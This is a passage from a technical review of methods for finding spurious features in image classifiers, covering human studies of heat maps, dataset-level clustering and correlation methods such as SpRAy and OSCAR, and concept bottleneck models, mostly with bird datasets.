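Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one group about possible spurious features and told the other nothing. Participants used the same 1-to-5 scale as in the 2020 study to rate how likely they were to recommend each model. The table shows the median ratings, with an asterisk for conditions that the paper reports as statistically significant.

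| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (predictions only) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Training-point ranking | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |

Participants rejected the faulty model only when they knew about the spurious feature and had TCAV scores. This condition was probably the easiest, since a TCAV chart has a bar labelled with the feature's name.

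The results for uninformed participants are a little better than the paper's conclusion suggests. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, they rated the faulty model a point lower than the sound one, while people who saw only predictions gave both a 4. The explanations seem to have raised some doubt, but participants did not reject the faulty model, which got a median rating of 3. Training-point ranking lowered the ratings of both models equally, so it didn't help uninformed participants tell them apart.

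A recommendation is also an imperfect measure of what people noticed. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants in its pilot studies considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Some of the 3s may therefore come from people who noticed the feature and didn't mind it.

### Information that people cannot see

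Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached a more optimistic conclusion by replacing the human viewer with a separate classifier network. They added a small square, a stripe or faint noise over the whole picture to one class of images in two simple computer-generated datasets. For each feature, they trained 100 faulty networks and 100 sound ones. The separate classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind to tell which kind had produced them. The Explainer Divergence Score is its accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks, so 50% means that it found no usable information.

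The score has a basis in information theory. The best possible classifier has an average error of 1 − *D* bits, where *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. *D* is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead because their classifiers usually performed worse than the best possible one.

The table shows the scores for integrated gradients. "Unrelated pictures" belong to classes without the planted feature and don't contain it.

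| Planted feature | Flat shapes, all pictures | Flat shapes, unrelated pictures | 3D scenes, all pictures | 3D scenes, unrelated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

In the 3D scenes, a single map of an unrelated picture was nearly always enough to identify a faulty network, although the maps show no obvious sign that a person could use. Training-point ranking also scored well above chance, at 67.5% to 88.7% across the two datasets. A method that extracts concepts from the network did worst, at 56.9% to 74.4%.

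A map can contain such information because many tiny differences add up. Suppose a map has 64 × 64 pixels with random speckle of standard deviation 1, and that reliance on the spurious feature shifts every pixel up or down by 0.05 in a fixed pattern. The shift is one-twentieth the size of the speckle, so a viewer who doesn't know the pattern would see only noise. But a classifier that has learned the pattern can flip the sign of the pixels that shift down and then add up all 4,096. The shifts add up to 4,096 × 0.05 = 205, while the summed speckle has a standard deviation of only √4,096 = 64. The average totals for faulty and sound networks are therefore 3.2 standard deviations apart, and a cut-off halfway between them classifies about 95% of maps correctly.

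The classifier learned from 140 labelled networks, all of which either had the same planted feature or were sound. It had no description of the square, but it had many examples of how relying on the square changes a network's map. An engineer with one network has no such examples, so the result doesn't contradict Adebayo and colleagues, who tested whether people could find the feature. Training the classifier on networks that rely on the square and testing it on networks that rely on the stripe would be closer to the engineer's problem.

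Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the earlier similarity measures. They constructed perfect heat maps for a stripe and maps of pure noise. On known-signal detection, the perfect maps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965. Their own score separated the two clearly, with 82.3% for the perfect maps and 51.2% for the noise. Adebayo and colleagues had found SSIM values near zero for pairs of random pictures, so the result presumably depends on how strong the noise is and how the researchers scale the maps. This is another reason to be cautious about interpreting a particular SSIM value.

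### Judging whether a bird label is right

Most other human studies test whether people can recognise a wrong prediction. This is a different task from finding a spurious feature, but a user who can't tell that a prediction is wrong is unlikely to look for the cause.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) ran 19 studies with 50 people each, using photographs from CUB and ImageNet. The studies hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM maps of CUB birds, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones.

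In another task, people saw Grad-CAM maps for four candidate species side by side and had to choose the correct species. They chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the network had been right, but only 26.4% of the time when it had been wrong, about the same as guessing. When asked instead which species the network had predicted, people were right 53.6% of the time on the misclassified photographs. People seem to have learned something from the maps about which species the network favoured, but not whether it was correct.

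*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, which gives unreliable answers. This objection applies less to the choice among four maps, because that choice has a correct answer.

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 people without special expertise whether a network's label for a picture was correct. As a control, they gave some of the participants a heat map from a program that highlights the most prominent object without using the classifier. The researchers had subtly altered some of the pictures to fool the network.

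| What people saw with the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal perturbation searches for the small part of a picture that best preserves the network's confidence. It significantly lowered people's accuracy on dog breeds, as did the similar training pictures. Grad-CAM did no better than the prominent-object map, which ignores the classifier. On unaltered ImageNet pictures, heat maps raised accuracy from about 85% to as much as 89%, but the prominent-object map also helped, so part of the benefit may have come from directing people's eyes to the object.

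Explanations worked better for birds when they showed which parts of two photographs the classifier had matched. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) tested this on the CUB bird dataset with 355 people. Its two classifiers compare a photograph with training pictures patch by patch, and the explanation boxes the five best-matching pairs of patches. With the better of the two classifiers, people rejected 53.5% of the wrong labels, compared with 41.2% when they saw no explanation. People who saw whole training pictures without boxes, from a classifier that compares whole images, rejected only 33.2%. A similar picture of the wrong species can make a wrong label look convincing, particularly if the two birds sit on similar perches.

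The boxes sometimes fell on the background, and the researchers suspect that this made people more sceptical. If so, the boxes showed people the kind of evidence that matters for causal confusion. The extra scepticism extended to correct labels, which people accepted less often (86.0% against 89.9%). Each group judged a different classifier on different photographs, which may account for some of these differences.

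Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested explanations made of named attributes. In one of their two studies, 342 people classified sparrows as Le Conte's or Savannah with the help of a model that reported six attributes, such as a striped chest. Some participants could change an attribute and see whether the predicted species changed. Across both studies, this kind of support improved accuracy only when people found the task difficult, could easily recognise the attributes and actively used the controls. In the other study, which used fraudulent emails, people who saw the attributes were right 68% of the time when the model was wrong, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer.

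People who know birds also seem to prefer this format. In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), users of a bird-identification app said that heat maps would be more helpful if they highlighted a few salient features, like the field marks that birders use. Such maps would be easier to read, but they could hide a classifier's reliance on the background, as could the preference for matching body parts in counterfactual explanations.

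### Where heat maps helped

In at least one careful experiment, heat maps have helped people discover a bias they did not know about. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) used a network that told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. About 240 people each saw five pictures with the network's predictions and, in most groups, heat maps. They then predicted the network's answers for seven new pictures without maps. They did this three times, with new examples each time.

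Colin and colleagues repeated the experiment with two plant families that the network distinguished by their leaves, and with kit foxes and red foxes, which an ImageNet network often confused. The table shows how often people predicted the network's answer after the third round. The control group saw maps of visually striking areas, computed without the network.

| Maps seen during learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
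|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Control | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Gradient | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2% | 85.3% | 58.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Occlusion | 78.1% | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

Over the three rounds, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no map for the huskies and wolves, but no method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues attribute this to the limit described earlier, that a heat map shows where the network found its evidence but not what that evidence was. This matters little for snow beside a husky, but highlighting a fox's ears does not help much when both species have ears. The more alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, the less the maps helped.

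The husky task was favourable in other ways too. The spurious feature was large, visible and present in the pictures that people studied. Half of the examples were misclassified, so participants could see huskies that the network had classified as wolves. By contrast, the engineer in Adebayo and colleagues' example might have only untagged X-rays and mostly correct predictions. For birds, this suggests that heat maps could help someone notice reliance on open water, especially if the maps include misclassified images, but would help much less to find which detail of a sparrow's breast caused an error.

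A map's usefulness to people was also only weakly related to its deletion score. Kim et al. and Nguyen et al. found that automatic measures of how well the highlighted area matches the object did little to predict how people performed.

Sometimes a plain set of pictures is as useful as an explanation. Sixt and colleagues asked 240 people to find the features used by a network that classified two kinds of animal made of blocks. The legs determined the correct class, but the animals' colour and the shape of their blocks also gave the network clues. A grid of pictures sorted by the network's logit helped people more than explanations based on automatically discovered concepts. It worked about as well overall as edited pictures that showed what would change the prediction, although the edited pictures made some features easier to identify.

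The study left out heat maps because colour and block shape occupy the same pixels, so a map can't separate them. The grid did not reliably reveal biases. In an earlier pilot with 30 people, *Two4Two* (2021), 43% found a colour bias and 47% a rotation bias from example pictures.

People can also find a bias without understanding it. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) studied a tool for checking whether algorithms treat groups fairly, and 42 of 70 people correctly identified the most disadvantaged group. Their ratings of how well they understood the tool were a poor guide to how well they did. People familiar with fairness metrics felt much more confident than the others, but their measured understanding was hardly better.

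### Features with no visible location

Some spurious features don't occupy any particular part of a picture. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) includes one in a new benchmark of clothing pictures, where a faint colour cast over the whole image corresponds to the type of clothing in up to 95% of cases. A network that relies on the cast can get its evidence from any pixel, so a heat map might be brightest on the clothing, and a viewer would conclude that the network was working as intended.

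Cameras and image software leave even less visible traces. For example, saving a photograph as a JPEG discards some fine detail, with the amount depending on the settings. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) found that these settings are weakly linked to the labels in ImageNet. On a scale from 0 (no link) to 1, the association was 0.047 in the standard version and 0.067 in a larger one. Networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to the traces.

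To test whether the correlation causes this sensitivity, the researchers gave each ImageNet class its own JPEG settings and varied the share of training photographs saved with them. As the share rose, the networks' features carried more information about the settings. At high shares, the networks became less accurate on the original test photographs and more accurate on test photographs saved with the same class-specific settings. They also became more sensitive to traces that the researchers had not linked to the labels, such as those left by resizing and by the make of the camera.

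Similar links between subject and camera settings occur in photographs from the web. Among about 40 million captioned pictures with camera data, those of birds and those of kitchens had clearly different exposure times. Bird datasets could also link individual species to particular cameras. If one person took a large share of the thirty training photographs of a species, traces of that person's camera might help a classifier predict the species. Stojnić and colleagues did not test heat maps, but these traces are in the bird's pixels as well as the background, so a heat map that highlights the bird would not rule out that the classifier relies on them.

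Maps may still contain information about such features, as Cardozo and colleagues' results for faint noise suggest, but a person would be unlikely to see it. Stojnić and colleagues' test doesn't depend on where the trace is. They classify a photograph by comparing it with labelled reference photographs, which they save in two ways. First the photographs of the correct class share its JPEG settings, and then those of all the other classes do. The difference in accuracy measures how much the settings interfere with recognition. Randomly changing colours, blurring pictures and turning some grey during training greatly reduced this interference.

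## Finding and naming spurious features across a whole dataset

A heat map of a single photograph can miss a spurious feature because the photograph doesn't contain it. About a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC had a source tag, so someone who checked five at random would have a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of seeing no tag. If a feature appears in only 1% of pictures, even 100 heat maps would miss it 37% of the time. A single odd map is also easy to dismiss as noise. Researchers therefore pool heat maps or the model's internal features across a whole dataset and look for recurring patterns.

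Pooling maps averages out noise, but it can't correct an error that all the maps share. In the experiment by Clark and colleagues, the watermark stood out on the maps whether or not the network had learned to rely on it. If a network didn't rely on the watermark, pooling thousands of such maps would only make it seem more certain that it did.

### Clustering heat maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues, who found the horse tag, designed a method called spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to sort heat maps into groups. Delzer and Bender describe the steps:

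1. Compute a heat map for every photograph with layer-wise relevance propagation, and shrink the maps, which makes the clustering faster and more robust.
2. Measure how similar each pair of maps *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ is, for example with exp(−‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖² / 2*σ*²), and keep only the similarities between near neighbours.
3. Put the similarities in a matrix *S* and compute *L* = *I* − *D*⁻¹*S*, where *I* is the identity matrix and *D* is a diagonal matrix with each map's total similarity to the others.
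4. Describe each map by its entries in the eigenvectors of *L* with the smallest eigenvalues, and cluster these short descriptions.

The eigenvectors help because they are nearly constant within a group of similar maps. Suppose 80 maps highlight the horse, 20 highlight the tag, and no map in one group resembles any map in the other. *L* then has two eigenvalues of exactly zero, and their eigenvectors take one value for all 80 horse maps and another for all 20 tag maps. Real groups overlap a little, so the eigenvalues are only close to zero and the values vary slightly within each group.

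For the horse pictures, SpRAy separated maps that highlighted the horse and rider from maps that highlighted the source tag and from maps that highlighted hurdles and similar scenery. A person still had to work out what the maps in each group had in common.

The tag was an easy case because it sat in a corner of the picture, so the maps of tagged pictures looked alike. The water behind a gull may be above, below or beside it, so two maps that both highlight water may share few bright pixels. Delzer and Bender note that the scores can also come from a deeper layer of the network, where separate channels tend to respond to separate concepts. This should make it easier to group pictures by what the network responded to rather than where it appeared in the picture.

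### Clustering when exceptions are rare

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on small datasets with very few exceptions to the spurious correlation. Most had 1,000 pictures for training and validation, with ten in the smallest group. SpRAy labeled each picture by its spurious feature, and the researchers compared these labels with the true ones. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy among the groups that SpRAy identified.

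| Pictures | Spurious feature | Accuracy of the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured squares | Brightness of the background | 82–100% |
| Ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 63–97% |
| Breast tissue | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment | 65–100% |
| Smiling faces | Strength of a watermark | 20–99% |
| Blond hair | Gender | No usable groups |

In the 20% case, only 6 of the 30 pictures that SpRAy grouped together belonged in the group. SpRAy produced no usable labels for four of the nine dataset versions, including one of the two tissue versions and one of the two smile versions.

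Even these results took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so Delzer and Bender plotted the maps in two dimensions and outlined the clusters by hand. They also tried many settings, and they doubt that someone who didn't already know the spurious feature could have found the same groups. Good clusters seemed to depend on the maps being consistent within each group and different between groups. Clear heat maps did not reliably lead to good clusters.

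Some of the failures are encouraging, however. On the tissue pictures, SpRAy grouped the images by a black bar that covered part of a few of them and happened to appear only in healthy tissue. On the hair pictures, it often grouped people by background colour. These groups counted as failures because the researchers were looking for the colour cast and gender, but someone who wasn't looking for a particular feature might have learned something useful from them.

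Poor group labels can make a correction harmful. The study's RR-ClArC method fine-tunes a network to be less sensitive to the spurious feature. On the follicle pictures, it raised the average accuracy over the four groups from 72.5% to 79.8% with the true group labels, but lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy's labels. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which needs no group labels, did best on six of the nine dataset versions, even when its competitors had the true labels. It edits pictures until the network's answer changes, and an expert then judges whether the answer should have changed. The expert here was a second network trained on balanced data, so the method had its own source of information about the right answer.

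### Inspecting features instead of pictures

A network's last layer adds up weighted features to get each logit, so people can inspect these features one at a time. Singla and Feizi (2021) did this in *Salient ImageNet*, selecting the features that contributed most to the network's predictions for each class. They then showed workers the five training pictures that activated each feature most strongly, with the responsible area highlighted, and asked whether that area was part of the object. Once a worker had labelled a feature as spurious, the feature's activation could mark the same kind of area in many other pictures without further labelling. With five features per class, covering the 1,000 classes of ImageNet would take 5,000 judgements, compared with more than a million to check every training picture.

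A worker can see that a feature responds to bird feeders, but not whether feeders can change the prediction. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. They multiply each feature by its weight for the class, so that the logit is the sum of the resulting list *ψ* plus a constant. They then apply principal component analysis to the lists for the class's training pictures, which finds the directions *v*₁, *v*₂, … in which the lists vary most. The logit then splits exactly into one contribution per direction:

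logit = constant + Σₗ (**1** · *v*ₗ) (*v*ₗ · (*ψ* − *ψ̄*)),

where *ψ̄* is the average list and **1** is a list of ones. People look at the pictures with the largest contribution from each direction and decide whether it represents something spurious.

For each suspected feature, Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for photographs that contain the feature but no object of the class, such as a feeder with no hummingbird. If the network still predicts "hummingbird", the feeder alone is enough to produce that prediction. They collected 75 such photographs for each of 100 classes, and others can use these photographs to test their own networks.

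This is much stronger evidence than a cluster of heat maps, and since the photographs are real, pasting artefacts can't explain the result. But it shows only what the network does when there is no hummingbird to recognise, not whether it would misclassify a sparrow at a feeder or fail to recognise a hummingbird without a feeder.

### Comparing the maps of three networks

If someone already suspects a feature and has labels for it, a statistical comparison can do some of the work of visual inspection. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, present such a method, OSCAR, which compares the heat maps of three networks. For Waterbirds, these would be:

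- the tested network, which names the type of bird
- an attribute network, which names the background
- a reference network, which names the type of bird but learned from data in which the background barely predicts it

OSCAR divides every picture into the same regions and ranks them by their average heat. For each network, it then takes the median rank of each region over the test set. If the tested network's ranking resembles the attribute network's, the tested network may be relying on the background. But the rankings could also agree for an innocent reason, such as all three networks responding most to the centre of the picture. OSCAR therefore uses a partial correlation, which removes whatever the reference network's ranking explains. If *r* is the ordinary correlation between two rankings, and T, A and R stand for the tested, attribute and reference networks, it equals

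(*r*_TA − *r*_TR · *r*_AR) / √((1 − *r*_TR²)(1 − *r*_AR²)).

Suppose the reference ranking has a correlation of 0.6 with the tested ranking and 0.5 with the attribute ranking. A correlation of 0.3 between the tested and attribute rankings would then be no more than expected from their correlations with the reference, and the partial correlation would be 0. If the tested and attribute rankings instead had a correlation of 0.8, the partial correlation would be 0.72.

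Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on faces, chest X-rays and brain scans. In the face data, a network learned to recognise blond hair from 10,000 photographs, including only 25 of blond men and 25 of women with other hair colours. Its partial correlation with a network that recognised gender was between 0.85 and 0.97, depending on the type of network and the regions. The corresponding correlations were 0.76 to 0.92 for the X-rays and 0.89 for the brain scans. When the researchers increased the share of exceptions in the training data to up to 40%, the correlation fell below zero for faces and to around zero for X-rays.

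They also compared OSCAR with a common alternative, checking whether a simple classifier can read the attribute from the network's features. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the classifier scored 0.982 for gender on the network trained on a skewed set of faces and 0.972 on the one trained on a balanced set. The two networks relied on gender to very different degrees, so being able to read an attribute from a network's features is poor evidence that the network relies on it.

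To check that OSCAR had found the right regions, Achara and colleagues weakened the network's features there and strengthened them in regions that seemed relevant to the task. For one network trained on faces, worst-group accuracy rose from 20.8% to 74.8%, compared with an average of 21.1% with scrambled maps. For another, it rose from 17.2% to 38.0%, compared with 27.1% with scrambled maps. On the X-rays, it rose from 25.9% to 30.3% for one network and fell slightly for the other. The regions were clearly useful for faces but hardly useful for X-rays, perhaps because both the disease and the signs of sex are spread over much of the picture.

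OSCAR's significance tests may find significance too easily, because they shuffle the regions as if each were an independent observation, but neighbouring regions of a heat map are usually similar. A Grad-CAM map from a ResNet-50 has only 49 cells before enlargement, fewer than the number of regions in any of the grids.

The method also assumes the pictures are roughly aligned, so that a region shows the same thing in each. This holds for cropped faces and X-rays. In bird photographs, a region might contain a wing in one picture and a reed in the next, and the median rank would mix the two.

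### Several patterns in one dataset

A single ranking for the whole dataset can also hide a feature that affects only some of the pictures. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, therefore calculate the partial correlations separately for each picture and produce two maps. The shortcut map shows where the tested network agrees with the attribute network after controlling for the reference network. The task map shows where the tested network agrees with the reference network after controlling for the attribute network. An algorithm then describes each picture's pair of maps as a mixture of eight recurring patterns, which the researchers call shortcut groups.

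In one group of face pictures, nine of the ten most typical were misclassified, and most of them showed blond men. The number eight is a practical choice and doesn't mean the network relies on eight different features. The maps also need careful reading, because a region scores highly whenever the two networks agree on its importance, even if its importance is lower than expected in both.

For Waterbirds, the researchers built a training set of 10,000 pictures, 98% of which had a background that matched the bird. They then used the groups to predict which test pictures the network would get wrong. The table shows the share of all errors that fell in the 20% of test pictures each method ranked as most likely to be misclassified.

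| Ranking based on | Vision transformer | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Shortcut maps alone | 22.6% | 20.4% |
| Strong agreement with the attribute network | 29.8% | 36.7% |
| Eight shortcut groups | 48.1% | 73.8% |
| Weak agreement with the reference network | 46.2% | 79.5% |
| Eight groups, including negative scores | 52.5% | 81.9% |

The groups did much better than chance, but so did a single score that measures how weakly a picture agrees with the reference network. Across five datasets and two types of network, this score beat the standard groups in nine of ten comparisons. It can also be computed without knowing any of the tested network's errors, whereas the groups' risk scores are based on the errors in half of the test pictures. Someone with a reliable reference network could more simply look at the pictures where its prediction differs from the tested network's.

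The best evidence that the maps distinguish bird from background comes from CUB's bird outlines. Birds covered 13.4% of the average picture. The brightest tenth of the dataset's average task map overlapped the birds by 57.5%, compared with 7.9% for the brightest tenth of its average shortcut map. But the comparison used averages of both maps and outlines, and the birds are usually near the centre, so a map that favoured the centre would also have scored well.

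When the researchers covered the eighth of each picture where the task map was brightest, accuracy fell by 13 to 27 percentage points. Covering the eighth where the shortcut map was brightest barely changed accuracy but widened the gap between the best and worst groups by 1 to 7 points. If the network relied on those shortcut regions, covering them should have narrowed the gap. The network may still have recognised the water from the remaining background, or the covering itself may have disturbed the network. Adjusting the features inside the network worked better. It narrowed the ResNet-50's initial gap of 24 points by 5.4 and the transformer's initial gap of 42 points by 9.7.

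### Concept circuits

OSCAR and its successor need labels for a feature, so they can locate one that is already suspected but can't find new ones. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, try to find spurious features in vision transformers without such labels. Each layer of a transformer contains a small network, called an MLP, that processes each patch of an image separately. They train a second model, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of all these MLPs from 6,144 features, only about 35 of which are active at a time. Because so few are active, each feature tends to stand for something recognisable, such as a wheel or a colour.

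The transcoder's weights show how strongly one feature can activate another in a later layer. For features *s* and *t*, the connection is

*w*(*s* → *t*) = (sum of what *s* writes to the layers between them) · (the pattern that *t* responds to).

Some features have a strong connection but are rarely active together, so Chen and colleagues multiply *w* by how often both are active. They call the resulting graph of features a concept circuit. To test whether the graph reflects what the network uses, they took 50 ImageNet classes and replaced the ten most important features of each with their average values. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, while replacing random features did not lower it. Replacing features chosen by *w* alone lowered it only to 48%.

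To find spurious features, the method starts from a feature that strongly raises a class's logit and looks for other features that are strongly connected to it but rarely active in pictures of the class. For freight cars it found graffiti, and for hummingbirds it found bird feeders, both of which Neuhaus and colleagues had also found. Chen and colleagues show results only for these two classes, so it is unclear how often the method would raise false alarms.

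A more basic problem is that the method looks for features that rarely appear with the class. It treats strongly connected features that are often present as causal. If nearly every photograph of a western gull shows the sea, the method would treat the sea as causal. Chen and colleagues try to avoid this by combining pictures from three datasets, but that helps only if at least one of them shows the class in other surroundings. The method could find something that occasionally appears with the object, such as graffiti, but miss the strong link between species and habitat that makes causal confusion likely in bird photographs.

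Chen and colleagues also used the circuits to reduce CLIP's reliance on the background in Waterbirds. They compared the features important in pictures with water and in pictures with land, and neutralised those important in only one kind of picture.

| Method | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 98% | 48% |
| SpLiCE, with land concepts removed by hand | 97% | 60% |
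| Sparse autoencoder | 99% | 53% |
| Concept circuits | 95% | 71% |
| Random active features removed | 100% | 22% |

This step needs labels, because someone has to sort the training pictures by background. In the standard training set, that nearly sorts them by bird too, since 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds and 98% of the birds on land are landbirds. The removed features could therefore include features of the birds, such as webbed feet, as well as features of the background, such as waves. The network may also have improved on waterbirds over land partly by predicting "waterbird" more often. Its accuracy on landbirds over water would show whether it did, but the paper reports accuracy for only two of the four groups, and that group is not one of them.

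### Naming a feature after where it is active

The sparse autoencoder in the table works on a similar principle but rewrites the output of a single layer as a combination of a few features. With either tool, people usually name a feature by looking at the pictures and patches where it is most active. This can be misleading because a transformer's layers exchange information between patches, so the bird's surroundings may activate a feature on the patches that show the bird.

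For example, suppose a feature's activation at a patch is

max(0, bird + water nearby − 1.5),

where "bird" is 1 on patches that show the bird, and "water nearby" is 1 if the bird is at sea. The feature has a value of 0.5 on a bird at sea and 0 everywhere else, including on the water and on birds on land. Anyone who looked at its most active patches would see only birds and probably call it "bird". If the logit for "gull" depended on this feature, the network would be relying on the sea, yet both the feature's name and its location would suggest that it relied on the bird. Changing the water while keeping the bird would expose the mistake.

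The same problem can affect the graffiti feature, which might respond to graffiti anywhere or only to graffiti on something that looks like a railway carriage. The table summarises what each method needs to find or locate features, and what people still have to do.

| Method | Needed in advance | Work left to people |
|---|---|---|
| SpRAy | Pictures sorted by class | Outlining and naming the groups |
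| *Salient ImageNet* | Pictures sorted by class | Judging a few features per class |
| Neuhaus and colleagues | Pictures sorted by class, and a large pool of other pictures | Judging features and choosing pictures without the object |
| OSCAR | Labels for the suspected feature, balanced training data and aligned pictures | Interpreting the highlighted regions |
| Shortcut groups | The same as OSCAR, plus known errors for ranking the pictures | Inspecting the patterns |
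| Concept circuits, to find features | A trained transcoder, and pictures of the class in varied surroundings | Naming the features |
| Concept circuits, to remove features | Pictures sorted by background | None |

### Predicting through named concepts

Another approach is to choose the names before training. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts from the photograph and then predicts the species from that list alone. If *c* = *g*(*x*) is the list of concept scores for photograph *x*, the species logits are *f*(*c*). When developers train both parts together, they minimise

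error for the species + *λ* · total error for the concepts,

where a larger *λ* forces the scores to match the concept labels more closely. A user can read the scores, correct a wrong one and see whether the predicted species changes.

The original bottleneck models used 112 of CUB's 312 attributes. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) rewrites CUB attributes as short phrases, such as "hooked seabird beak", "striped breast" and "brown wing", so that several kinds of concept model can use the same list.

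Such a model can still use the background, even though these concepts describe the bird. Only the second part is limited to the concepts. The first part receives the whole photograph and can use anything in it to predict "brown wing".

The usual training labels even encourage this. The original models gave every photograph of a species the same concept labels, chosen by majority vote, to smooth over the annotators' mistakes. If *h*(*y*) is 1 for species with black wings and 0 for the others, the best prediction of "black wing" from photograph *x* is

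*P*(black wing | *x*) = Σ_y *h*(*y*) · *P*(*y* | *x*).

The score for "black wing" is the total probability of all black-winged species, so anything that helps predict the species also helps predict the concept. If 90% of the birds photographed on one kind of sea cliff are cormorants and the rest are white-winged gulls, a photograph of the cliff alone should get a score of 0.9 for "black wing". The link between background and concept is weaker when black-winged species live in many habitats, which fits the concept models' advantage on TravelingBirds.

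### Is wing colour read from the wing?

Saralajew and colleagues cite two tests of where the concept scores come from. Margeloiu and colleagues used heat maps and found examples in which concepts such as wing pattern and leg colour depended on the whole bird. A later benchmark used CUB's body-part positions to check whether the brightest point of a concept's map lay near the right part. Most concepts of standard bottleneck models failed this test with eight underlying networks.

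A model that predicts leg colour from the plumage is at least using part of the bird, and not necessarily the background. The plumage may identify the species just as well. But the score for leg colour is misleading, because it would hardly change if someone recoloured the legs. The benchmark also has the usual limits of heat maps. For example, the brightest point can lie on the wing while most of the heat is spread over the water. Saralajew and colleagues' own test, described earlier, is more direct because it restricts the network to small patches of the picture.

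Even a correctly placed concept can carry hidden information, which researchers call leakage. Suppose two species both have black wings, but the model scores that concept 0.97 for one and 0.91 for the other because they live in different places. The second part of the model can then use the scores to tell the species apart. Saralajew and colleagues cite an argument by Espinosa Zarlenga that some leakage is necessary when the list of concepts is too short to identify every class, provided the extra information comes from the right place. CUB's list is too short in this sense, so leakage alone is not evidence of a fault, but leakage from the bird's surroundings is.

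A model may also predict a concept without using it. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) lists the concept scores for individual CUB photographs alongside each concept's contribution. For one photograph, the model gave black wings, black upperparts and a black forehead scores of 1.0, but each contribution rounded to zero. Someone who read only the scores might think the model identified the bird by its black plumage.

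### Removing spurious information from concepts

Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, try to remove confounding from the concept labels before the model learns them. They use a two-stage regression from economics. The first stage predicts the concepts from the class label, and the model then learns these predictions instead of the original annotations. This removes influences that vary between photographs of the same species, such as evening light that makes a grey wing look brown.

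The method can't remove an influence that all photographs of a species share. If every cormorant is photographed on a sea cliff, predicting "black wing" from the species label leaves the link between cliffs and black wings intact. It may even strengthen the link, as majority voting does, because the new labels depend only on the species. The method therefore seems better suited to correcting noisy annotations than to removing reliance on habitat.

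Another approach lets users remove concepts that the model shouldn't use. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) do this in two steps. Users first look at the concepts behind the model's predictions and delete the undesirable ones. The method then uses the deleted concepts to estimate which training photographs contain the spurious feature, and retrains the model with added variations of the photographs and more weight on exceptions to the spurious pattern. This reduced reliance on known spurious features more than earlier retraining methods did.

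The retraining matters because deleting one concept doesn't change the others. If "water" is on the list, a user can delete it, but the score for "hooked seabird beak" may still be higher when there is water behind the bird. The two steps also work only if the spurious feature has its own recognisable concept. CUB's attributes describe only birds, so in a model built on them, water could influence the predicted species only through concepts with names like "hooked seabird beak", and a user reading the list would find nothing to delete.

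## Checking a suspected feature by intervention

When a heat map suggests that a classifier may rely on the water in a photograph, the most direct check is to change the water, run the classifier again, and measure how much the logits change. This works even if the model has no named concept for water.

### From a heat map to a test

Take the jay that a classifier labelled a little blue heron, possibly because of the wetland behind it. Suppose the heat map for "heron minus jay" is bright on the reeds. The test has four steps:

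1. State the suspicion precisely enough that it could turn out to be wrong. "The background matters" is too vague. "Reeds and shallow water raise the heron logit relative to the jay logit" is testable.
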